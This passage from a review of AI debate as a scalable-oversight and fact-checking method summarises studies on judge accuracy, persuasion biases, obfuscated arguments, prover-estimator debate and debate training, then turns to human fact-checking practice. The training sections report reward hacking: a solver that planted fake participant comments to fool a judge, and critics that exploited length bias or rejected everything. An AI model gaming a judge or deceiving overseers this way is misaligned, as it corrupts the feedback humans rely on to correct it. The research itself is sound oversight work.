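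Debate lost its overall lead when compared with this more realistic adviser. When the article was hidden, judges were more accurate with the adviser than with a debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with the adviser. Debate's one important advantage was that judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice, though they also rejected more right ones. With the lone adviser, they accepted its choice about as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

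Rejecting some correct answers in order to catch more errors can lower a judge's accuracy when the adviser is usually right. Suppose the adviser is right on 85 of 100 questions. A judge who always agrees also gets 85 right. A judge who rejects one in ten of the correct answers keeps only 76.5 of them, and must catch 57 percent of the 15 errors to get back to 85. Being more skeptical may still be worthwhile for oversight, because approving everything would train a model to repeat its mistakes.

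### When is a critic worth hearing?

Elasky and colleagues used this more realistic comparison in May 2026, with much newer models. In their debates, a proposer defends its own solution, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge with the same information decides whether the solution is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles.

Accuracy would flatter a judge that approves everything. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, such a judge is right 70 percent of the time but never catches an error. Elasky and colleagues instead use macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculate

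F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and average the two results. The judge that approves everything gets 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

In the next table, the gain is the change in macro-F1, in points, when a critic is added to the proposer. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a reviewed sample of its correct verdicts.

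| Task, proposer and critic, judge | Debater solves alone (%) | Judge solves alone (%) | Gain | Judge checks, no critic (%) | Judge checks, debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | 73.7 | 65.2 | +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Code, Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |
| Code, gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | 67.7 | 59.0 | +1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 12.5 | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
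| Puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 28.8 | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |

Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. In those three, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points but remained statistically reliable.

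The debater's lead in solving problems does not explain the difference. The large Qwen model led its judge by 8.5 points and debate helped, while the large gpt-oss model led its judge by 8.7 points and debate did not. Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions instead:

- The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads the solution alone.
- The judge must treat the critic's objections as claims to check. If the critic names an input on which a program fails, for example, the judge should work out what the program does with that input, and not merely note that the critic disagrees.

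Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. The gpt-oss judge even did much less of its own checking when a critic was present.

This account is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it. Even if the critic's advantage had nothing to do with the gains, the three successful pairings would have the three largest advantages one time in ten by chance, and the researchers considered other explanations first. Both conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment also can't show whether either matters without the other. The conditions do fit Kenton and colleagues' results, in which debate didn't help a judge that was as good as the debaters, or one that was probably too weak to check their arguments. But Elasky and colleagues caution that their test doesn't apply directly to debates with assigned sides.

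Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening gave the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time as judges who saw the full debate. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round and three. A single independent critique may therefore be enough in practice, and it takes fewer model calls. Rebuttals may still help when a debater lies. In the three pairings, the proposer was defending its own answer and not trying to deceive anyone, but in the Norhaven debate, the first debater lied in round 2 and only a rebuttal exposed it.

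### Human judges with prior beliefs

People often already have an opinion about a claim when they judge it. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges in the United States. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The judges assessed 121 factual claims, including one about whether men tend to have more antibodies than women after exposure. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It could cite web pages, including unreliable ones for the false side, but the judges saw only its arguments.

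The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after each procedure, based on 448 sessions of each.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 56.0 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The groups differed mainly in consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15 points) than for sceptics (5 points). But the difference between the groups was not reliable in a test that accounted for repeated answers from the same person (p = 0.13).

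The order of the sessions and the selection of judges also weaken the comparison between debate and consultancy, even with 896 sessions. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then invited 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. By then these judges had more practice, and they may have been better at weighing arguments in general. The rise from 63.2 to 70.1 percent doesn't depend on this comparison, but the study had no condition in which judges only thought about the claim again, so some of the rise may have come from reconsidering it.

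The consultancy results also show how strongly a lone adviser can mislead people. Judges who began with the right answer and heard a consultant argue against it kept that answer only 49 percent of the time. Across all sessions, judges were right 84 percent of the time when the consultant was right and 37 percent when it was wrong. At these rates, a consultant that was right on 70 percent of the claims would bring judges to about 70 percent accuracy, the same as debate. In practice the rates would probably change, because an adviser tends to be wrong on the harder claims. Still, a large part of debate's ten-point lead may come from how often the researchers made the consultant argue the wrong side.

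In October 2026, Carro and colleagues avoided the problem of practice by giving each person only one session. They analysed answers from 507 people in five conditions. Each judge had to pick the true statement from a pair. The statements concerned ten technologies and discoveries, such as supersonic aircraft and printing human organs. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides from memory.

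Among the 92 judges in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028). Nineteen judges switched to the right answer and four switched to the wrong one. Among the 80 judges in consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, with 16 switching to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Yet the consultancy judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than in debate.

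This is good evidence that the debates changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but not that they made people reliable judges. With 92 people, a score of 57.6 percent has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is hard to distinguish from guessing. People who began with the false general belief improved from 20.0 to 44.4 percent but were still wrong more often than right.

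The experiment is also too small to show that debate beats consultancy. The final scores, 57.6 and 48.8 percent, could easily differ this much by chance (p is about 0.25 in a simple test). The change was clearly larger in debate, but the debate judges started ten points lower and had more room to improve.

In another condition, 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit carries over to related claims. But that rate is again statistically compatible with guessing, and the difference from the main condition could be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

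### Why the two studies disagree about model judges

Both teams also used language models as judges, with seemingly opposite results. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas based on the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of real participants. After debates in which the debaters knew these details, GPT-4o with a persona was right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for people and 69.8 percent for GPT-4o without a persona. The team concludes that models with personas could be reliable supervisors.

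Carro and colleagues found no such general benefit. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after debate. The first column of figures is for judges with no assigned belief. For the second, the researchers instructed each model to hold a true general belief in half of the cases and a false one in the other half.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
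| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 → 90.4 | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 79.0 | 52.3 → 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.9 | 53.8 → 60.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |

Of these changes, only the gains for GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief and for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with one are statistically reliable. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent without an assigned belief. All these results come from the same 100 pairs of statements, which each model judged with the debaters in both orders.

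Both teams tested GPT-4o as a judge, so the choice of judge cannot fully explain why their results differ. After debate, GPT-4o scored lower with a belief (60.9 percent) than without one (84.9 percent) in Carro and colleagues' experiment, but higher with a persona (78.5 percent) than without one (69.8 percent) in Rahman and colleagues'.

The most important difference is probably that the beliefs assigned to models in Carro and colleagues' experiment implied an answer. For example, a model told that supersonic aircraft do not exist will naturally reject a statement about a ban on supersonic passenger flights. Before the debate, models gave the answer that matched their assigned belief in 87 percent of cases, so the design almost guaranteed accuracy near 50 percent. The instructions also told the judge to stay in character but to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. A judge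 that did not change its mind may therefore have been following its role rather than misjudging the debate.

The COVID-19 beliefs had much less influence on judges' answers. Whether someone trusts vaccines has little bearing on whether they think men have more antibodies than women. Before the debate, mainstream believers among Rahman and colleagues' human judges were right only about two points more often than sceptics. Among Carro and colleagues' debate judges, people with the true general belief were ahead by 42 points. Rahman and colleagues' experiment mostly tested whether judges could use new information, while Carro and colleagues' mostly tested whether they would abandon a belief that pointed to the wrong answer.

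The studies also differed in the debaters' access to sources. Rahman and colleagues' debaters could cite web pages that the judge had not seen, much as the QuALITY debaters could quote a story hidden from the judge. Carro and colleagues' debaters had no such material, and most of the judges already knew the answers when they were not assigned a belief. Judges that started at 86 or 92 percent accuracy had little to learn from a debate.

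Finally, the 78.5 percent is a score after debate, while Carro and colleagues mainly report how much accuracy changed. A model judge can score highly because it already knew the answers, even if the debate didn't help it. These differences make the results compatible, but neither team varied them one at a time, so it's uncertain how much each contributed. It's also unclear why a persona would make GPT-4o almost nine points more accurate.

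### Several judges after one debate

Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same debates several times and took the majority verdict. Three votes raised accuracy by about four points, and more votes didn't raise it further. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point, probably because hearing only one side leads the judge into the same mistakes each time.

In Carro and colleagues' study, people scored highest when their answers were combined by vote. The researchers formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and answered separately. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of the groups before debate and 62.5 percent after. Giving more confident people more weight raised the final figure to 65.3 percent, a difference of only two groups.

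Most of this rise came from the debate rather than the voting. Across the three conditions that supplied the answers, individuals were right about 58.6 percent of the time after debate. A majority vote among three independent people with that accuracy would be right 62.8 percent of the time, almost exactly the groups' result. The groups existed only in the analysis, so the result doesn't show how people would behave if they knew they were part of a jury.

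Discussing a debate with other people did not make judges more accurate. In another condition, people read a debate, answered, and then discussed it for three to ten minutes in chat rooms of two to four people. Their accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people instead discussed the claim with two language models that argued for opposite sides, accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

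When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. A simple vote after the debate, without discussion, reached 53.8 percent. Accuracy fell most, from 92.6 to 81.9 percent, in panels where most members held the true belief.

The copies also gave up correct minority positions more often than wrong ones. The table shows how often judges in the minority switched sides in discussions that did not require consensus.

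| Panel | Correct minority gave up (%) | Wrong minority was corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8 | 17.7 |
| 7 copies of one model | 16.5 | 8.6 |
| 3 judges, mixed models | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| 7 judges, mixed models | 11.1 | 27.8 |

Carro and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Wrong positions may be more persuasive among copies of one model, or judges assigned a false belief may have clung to their instructions more firmly. Hao and colleagues' results favour the second, since their copies of GPT-4o had no assigned beliefs and were swayed more easily by right answers than by wrong ones.

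In panels of seven judges that mixed different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The contrast with same-model panels was statistically clear for seven judges but not for three. The judges in mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models. Carro and colleagues did not test a vote in mixed panels, so the seven judges might have done just as well by voting straight after the debate.

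## How can a debater win while being wrong?

Debate assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A wrong debater can still win if the judge responds to style instead of evidence, or if the argument is so complex that nobody finds the flaw before the debate ends. Training can make both problems worse, because a model rewarded for a judge's approval learns to say whatever wins approval, whether or not it is true.

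### Style that sways the judge

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how far style alone can sway human judges, using four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. Both models had the story and instructions not to invent facts. The judges knew only what the debaters told them.

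The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four styles that exploit known weaknesses in human judgment: extra length, technical-sounding language, faulty logic, or reliance on first impressions. The new style favoured the culprit's accuser in half of the rewritten dialogues and the innocent suspect's accuser in the other half. Each of 369 people judged one of 68 dialogues and received a small bonus if they named the culprit.

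Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2). People sided with the first speaker 67 percent of the time when that speaker had the manipulated text and 50 percent of the time when the opponent had it. The shift is about half that difference. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant, because only about 75 people judged each style, so the study can't show which styles work.

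The effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary debate. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated dialogue only if it moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. They also left the opponent's text unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the padding or the faulty logic. This is a serious gap in a test of debate, which is supposed to work because opponents expose such things. The preselection is less of a flaw than it seems, because training would also favour whatever sways the judge, and far more thoroughly.

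These were also close cases. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when that debater spoke second. That is about half the time overall, so style could have had a large influence on their verdicts. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between the two figures to speaking order. But each story used only one order, so the comparison is between two stories and two others, and the culprits in one pair may have been easier to spot.

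Only 30 percent of judges could say which side had the manipulated text. Those who could chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but judges were asked about it after giving their verdict, so some may have named the side they had already rejected. Among the 242 people who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. Future studies could test whether judges do better when told to look for such evidence.

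### Do models argue better for what they believe?

Judges would have some protection if models argued less persuasively for claims they consider false. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, looked for this effect in four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. They started with 300 questions of morality and opinion and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer when the question was reworded. The models then argued both sides of each question before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when they defended the position they had taken beforehand.

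This fits the premise of debate, but it could also be because the judge shared the debaters' opinions. The judge picked the same side of a given question about 85 percent of the time, whichever models were debating, so it probably had opinions of its own. If the debaters had the same opinions, they would win more often with positions they believed in, even if their arguments were no better. The arguments may not have been better, because when GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model without being told which side the model believed, it rated the arguments against the model's own position as clearer and more relevant.

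None of the questions had a correct answer, so the experiment does not show whether judges were more accurate. A model would presumably argue for a false belief as persuasively as for a true one. Letting debaters choose their side, as in the original game, may not help much either. When Carro and colleagues described to models a judge whose views conflicted with theirs, the models often chose to defend the judge's view.

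### Arguments too complex to refute

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe what they call obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that neither debater can locate. They found this problem in debates between people about physics questions, and they found no remedy for it. They had already closed several other loopholes. For example, they stopped debaters from using an ambiguous word and later choosing whichever meaning was convenient, by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued.

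Suppose, for example, that Alice claims 8,051 is prime because it has no divisor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60, and none from 61 to 89. She doesn't need to check larger divisors, because each would pair with one below 90. Bob tries the possible divisors, finds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, and disputes her claim about the third range.

Now suppose the number has more than 600 digits. A quick test can still show that it isn't prime without revealing a divisor, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. Both debaters know that one of Alice's ranges must contain a divisor, but neither knows which. If Bob picks a range without one, Alice's claim about that range is true and she wins. In the prime-counting example from Irving and colleagues' game, Bob could always tell which half contained the error, because their analysis gives the debaters unlimited computing power.

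The judge can't simply distrust such arguments, because honest ones can look the same. If Alice truthfully argues that the number is not prime, she has to prove that the quick test works, which takes many steps. Bob can reply that one of the steps must be wrong, although he can't say which. In both debates, the judge sees one side make a long argument and the other insist that it has a hidden flaw. Spot checks help little, because if one of 1,000 steps is wrong, checking 50 at random finds it only 5 percent of the time.

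Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool anyone, since Bob could explain that finding divisors is hard and that failing to name them proves nothing. They consider their physics debates more realistic because the honest and dishonest arguments looked alike. They are less sure how much obfuscation adds in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater can already be ambiguous or change the subject.

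Ordinary fact-checks rarely depend on a problem that nobody can solve, but limits on time and length can have the same effect. A debater might base a claim about a city's spending on 400 budget lines, one of them wrong, when the opponent has only three short turns to find the error.

### Pricing a flaw that nobody can find

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond to this problem by changing Bob's job. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. A round works as follows:

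1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the topic of the next round. In the last round, a human judges a claim small enough to check.

Alice earns points by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, and Bob loses whatever she gains. In the last round her reward is

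s × (truth − p)

where p is Bob's probability, truth is 1 or 0, and s is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 otherwise. Earlier rounds use a similar formula to check whether Bob's estimates are consistent with one another.

Suppose Alice's argument has 100 subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 99 percent chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says "too low", she gains 0.01 points 99 percent of the time and loses 0.99 points the rest of the time, so she gains nothing on average. The same is true if she says "too high". Bob can still rate her main claim as false, because he knows one of the subclaims is false.

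An honest Alice should be able to win, and for this her argument has to be stable. Small errors in the subclaims must not have a large effect on the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if

P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors coincide. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. At least ten of the 40 have to be wrong before the majority disappears. Ten is a quarter of 40, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that all have to hold, one error is enough, so ρ is 100. A 1 percent chance of error in each step could then make the conclusion certain to fail.

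With d levels of subclaims below the main one, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. If she gives correct answers only a share a of the time, Bob can hold her average reward to

a / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a small error that shrinks as Bob computes more. Training Alice to maximise her reward should therefore make her more accurate. The limit on a dishonest Alice doesn't depend on stability. If an argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it, even if it is correct.

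In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Beth Barnes objected that the protocol does not solve her original examples. The difficulty in those examples was telling long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, which a protocol that rejects both does not do. Irving agreed with her overall assessment. The result is still valuable, because wrongly rejecting a true answer is usually safer than accepting a false one, but nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

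The proof also assumes that an honest Alice knows the answers to her own subclaims, that Bob has roughly the same knowledge and skills as she does, and that the human's final judgment is correct. Irving acknowledges that a much stronger Alice could hide flaws from Bob.

Bob might need an impractical amount of computation. The upper bound on it contains the factor 2³ᑫ/η², where q is the number of subclaims per round. With five subclaims, 2³ᑫ is 32,768. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, an honest Alice may earn as little as 1/256 of a point, and η has to be smaller than that. Bob might need much less computation than the bound allows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version of the main theorem in July 2026, because an earlier version defined stability incorrectly.

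Brown-Cohen and Irving explain that stable arguments do exist whenever a claim has enough independent evidence. As with votes, copies add nothing, so the human judge would have to recognise that three news reports based on the same press release are one piece of evidence.

Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails*, the first test of the protocol with trained language models, used long-text reasoning tasks with verifiable answers. It reports misaligned incentives even though the rewards were designed to match the theory.

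### Why competition guarantees no information

A debate can also fail without clever rhetoric or hidden flaws, because the debaters' messages give the judge no information. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) analyse this possibility as cheap talk, the game theory term for messages that people can send without penalty or commitment.

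A message m should change a judge's odds that a claim is true as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(m | claim true) / P(m | claim false)

Suppose a judge thinks a claim is 60 percent likely to be true, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The judge then reads a message that debaters write for 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. The odds rise to 6 to 1, or about 86 percent. If debaters write that message for 80 percent of false claims too, the probability stays at 60 percent.

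A debater assigned to argue "supported" wins if the judge gives that verdict, whether or not the claim is true, so it may write the same confident message either way. A judge who knows this will ignore the message, and the debater then gains nothing by writing a more informative one. Neither has a reason to change, so this is an equilibrium. A perfectly rational judge then does only as well as without a debate, and a real judge who believes the messages may do worse.

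This is a worst case, and the same game can have other equilibria in which messages are informative. Chen and colleagues accept that the debates in Khan and colleagues' experiments were informative. Their theorem shows only that competition doesn't guarantee informative messages, not that it prevents them. The argument is also weaker when the judge can verify quotations. In the Norhaven debate, the debater arguing "supported" can sound as confident as the opponent, but cannot produce a genuine quotation showing that the company still samples as it did in 2020.

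Chen and colleagues rank three kinds of exchange: cooperation first, then consensus-seeking, then competition. I don't think the mathematics supports this ranking. In their definitions, they assume the worst equilibrium for the judge under competition and the best one under cooperation and consensus-seeking. They also assume that cooperative debaters want to inform the judge, which is most of what they set out to prove.

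Their experiments are better evidence. In the cooperative protocol, two models answer separately and debate only if they disagree. In the debate, each adds evidence the other missed, accepts the other's correct points, looks for weaknesses in its own claims and states its confidence. Software checks the quotations, and a judge decides.

The task was to find mistakes in GPT-4's answers. The next table gives average F2 scores over ten runs. F2 is similar to F1 but gives more weight to finding every mistake:

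F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged answers that contain a mistake, and recall is the share of mistaken answers that the procedure flags. The first model in each pair was also the judge.

| Pair | Better single model | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
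| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Cooperation beat competition by 12 to 37 points, but it beat the better single model by at most 2.6 points, and one pair of models scored 1.5 points lower than its better model did alone. Cooperation also beat a vote among repeated answers from one model when both methods used the same number of tokens.

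The large gap between cooperation and competition partly reflects how readily the judge reported a mistake. Competitive debate mainly reduced recall, which F2 weights heavily. If 60 percent of the answers contained mistakes, a program that flagged every answer would score 88, more than anything in the table. The competing models also debated every question, even when they already agreed. When Chen and colleagues let them skip those questions, as the cooperating models did, competition scored higher but still below cooperation.

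Replacing the judge changed the average score by 22.88 points in competitive debates and by only 0.03 in cooperative ones. Cooperation therefore looks like a sensible default for models that have no reason to deceive. It offers less protection against a model that has such a reason, because it relies on the debaters to follow an instruction to be helpful.

### When the reward is the judge's approval

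Most of these experiments only prompted models to debate, although Irving and colleagues had meant debate mainly as a training method. Early attempts to train language models through debate did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to report a gain, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

When a judge makes systematic errors, a model trained on its verdicts can learn to exploit those errors instead of learning to answer correctly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues studied whether a critic can prevent this. They trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training.

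In the version without a critic, the judge read each solution eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable verdicts. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of unfavourable verdicts. If six of eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A third version based rewards on the answer key, to show how much the model could learn from perfect feedback.

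Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell. The model had learned to write solutions that looked right to the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained text disguised as a comment from another participant. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

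With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 with the answer key. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45 percent

of the gap. Two points is a modest gain. The lasting accuracy matters more, because developers who have no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

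Part of the delay may simply come from slower learning, though. To keep the debate stable, the researchers made each training step four times smaller and used only half of the examples to train the solver. A model that learns more slowly will also take longer to learn bad habits. Slower learning would not easily explain the higher peak, but a comparison at equal learning speed would make the result much more convincing.

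The critic exploited the judge's bias towards longer text. In preliminary runs without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Late in training, the critic rarely confirmed correct solutions, even though its prompt asked it to, because it received no reward for agreeing.

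Other results from these experiments are more encouraging. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was the easier way to win. When they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words, letting the solver rebut made the judge more reliable. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but their judges were stronger and their debaters had no debate training.

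### When the critic wins too often

In a similar experiment, reported in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solutions became more accurate, and improved more than when a lone adviser defended them. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh language. A stronger judge made the same mistake, though more slowly and less often.

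The solver improved even though its correct answers were losing, because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem and only the differences between their rewards matter. If the judge accepts 10 percent of correct solutions and 2 percent of wrong ones, correct solutions still receive a higher reward on average.

Both teams found that critics learn to exploit the judge, but only Kenton and colleagues contained the problem. They point out that Wells and colleagues' models could already solve most of the problems at the start and had little room to reason, while their own experiments used harder problems and more capable models. Their word limits may matter just as much. No experiment has varied these factors separately. Wells and colleagues also report only one training run for each setting, and they refined their prompts more for debate than for the lone adviser.

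It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many responses from the debaters, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and keeping those the judge preferred. More rounds made the judge harder to exploit, but optimising the critic as well as the solver had no measurable benefit. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, however, training with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic. Training can produce behaviour that the model would otherwise almost never show, but selecting among its responses cannot, so a fixed critic may be adequate only under mild optimisation pressure.

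A critic that makes the judge reject true claims is a more serious problem in fact-checking than in training a solver, because readers of a fact-check rely on the verdict, while developers can discard the judge once the solver has improved. Even a critic that can recognise the truth may be unable to correct such a judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the answer key, it learned to recognise correct solutions reasonably well but was slow to learn to convince the judge of them.

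## How do human fact-checkers work, and what does the comparison show?

Human fact-checkers also have several people look at each claim, and some systems built from language models imitate this practice. DebateCV, designed by He and colleagues, is modelled on the "star chamber" at PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, where editors meet to settle a verdict. The resemblance is loose, because PolitiFact's editors have no assigned sides and each has a vote, so their meeting is closer to a panel discussion than to a judged debate.

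### From a claim to a published verdict

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute, sets a common standard for the profession. Independent assessors check each applicant against the 31 criteria in the IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*. The network doesn't admit organisations if a state, party or politician controls their editorial work.

Fact-checkers begin by choosing a claim. Under the code, they should pick claims mainly for their reach and importance, and should not concentrate unduly on one side. The British charity Full Fact gives priority to claims that could do the most harm, according to its *How we fact check*. FactCheck.org (2025), in *Our Process*, aims to spend equal time on statements by Republicans and Democrats, and its staff drop any claim that proves accurate. Published fact-checks therefore tend to cover false claims,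 which probably explains why "refuted" is such a common label in AVeriTeC, the dataset built from fact-checkers' work.

The fact-checker then asks the speaker for evidence. FactCheck.org places the burden of proof on whoever made the claim, and its staff do their own research if the speaker's material doesn't support it. PROClaim, the courtroom-style system for COVID-19 claims, put the burden on whoever disputed the claim when it counted "inconclusive" as "supported". Under the IFCN code, fact-checkers should not delay a check because the speaker fails to reply. If the speaker replies by adding caveats, the fact-checker may still rate the original words.

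The code requires fact-checkers to use the best available primary sources and more than one named source for each key element of the claim, unless only one relevant source exists. They must also give readers enough detail to repeat the work. *PolitiFact's checklist for thorough fact-checking* (Holan, 2022) gives the order in which PolitiFact's reporters look for evidence. After contacting the speaker, they read earlier fact-checks on the subject, search the web with several different wordings, try specialised databases, talk to experts and consult books. They ask each expert whether anyone the expert respects might disagree. Finally, they ask themselves which source, person or angle they have missed.

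Other people then review the draft. Full Fact has a second researcher read everything before publication. At FactCheck.org, a line editor checks for missing context, a copy editor corrects the style, and a fact-checker goes through the article word by word. The director of the research centre that runs the site usually reads it too, making four reviewers who took no part in the reporting.

PolitiFact adds a vote by editors. The reporter and an editor first bring the story to a conclusion together, PolitiFact's editor told the American Press Institute. The reporter then recommends a rating, and under PolitiFact's published principles, a panel of at least three editors decides. PolitiFact staff explained at a public event that a majority is enough.

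*Tuning the Truth-O-Meter* (Adair, 2012) describes one such decision. About ten hours before President Obama's State of the Union address, a PolitiFact editor heard an Obama adviser say on television how many jobs businesses had created. Obama put the number at more than three million in 22 months. A reporter checked the figures and concluded by early afternoon that they were right.

The rating still depended on whether Obama was taking credit, because economists had often told PolitiFact that one leader's policies have a fairly small effect on such a large economy. The reporter, Adair and a deputy editor couldn't choose between "Half True" and "Mostly True". They received the text twenty minutes before the speech and talked again, and each of them switched sides at some point. A fourth colleague was undecided too. They settled on "Half True" because they thought Obama was implicitly crediting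 his own policies. Many readers objected, and the next morning PolitiFact changed the rating to "Mostly True".

The journalists in this case accepted the numbers but disagreed about what the sentence implied and where one rating ends and the next begins. About a year earlier, PolitiFact had also changed its rule. Until then, it had often rated such claims "True" if the figures were right, whoever was taking the credit. Models that read the same passages can differ in a similar way, as when two sizes of Qwen applied different standards of proof to the AVeriTeC claims.

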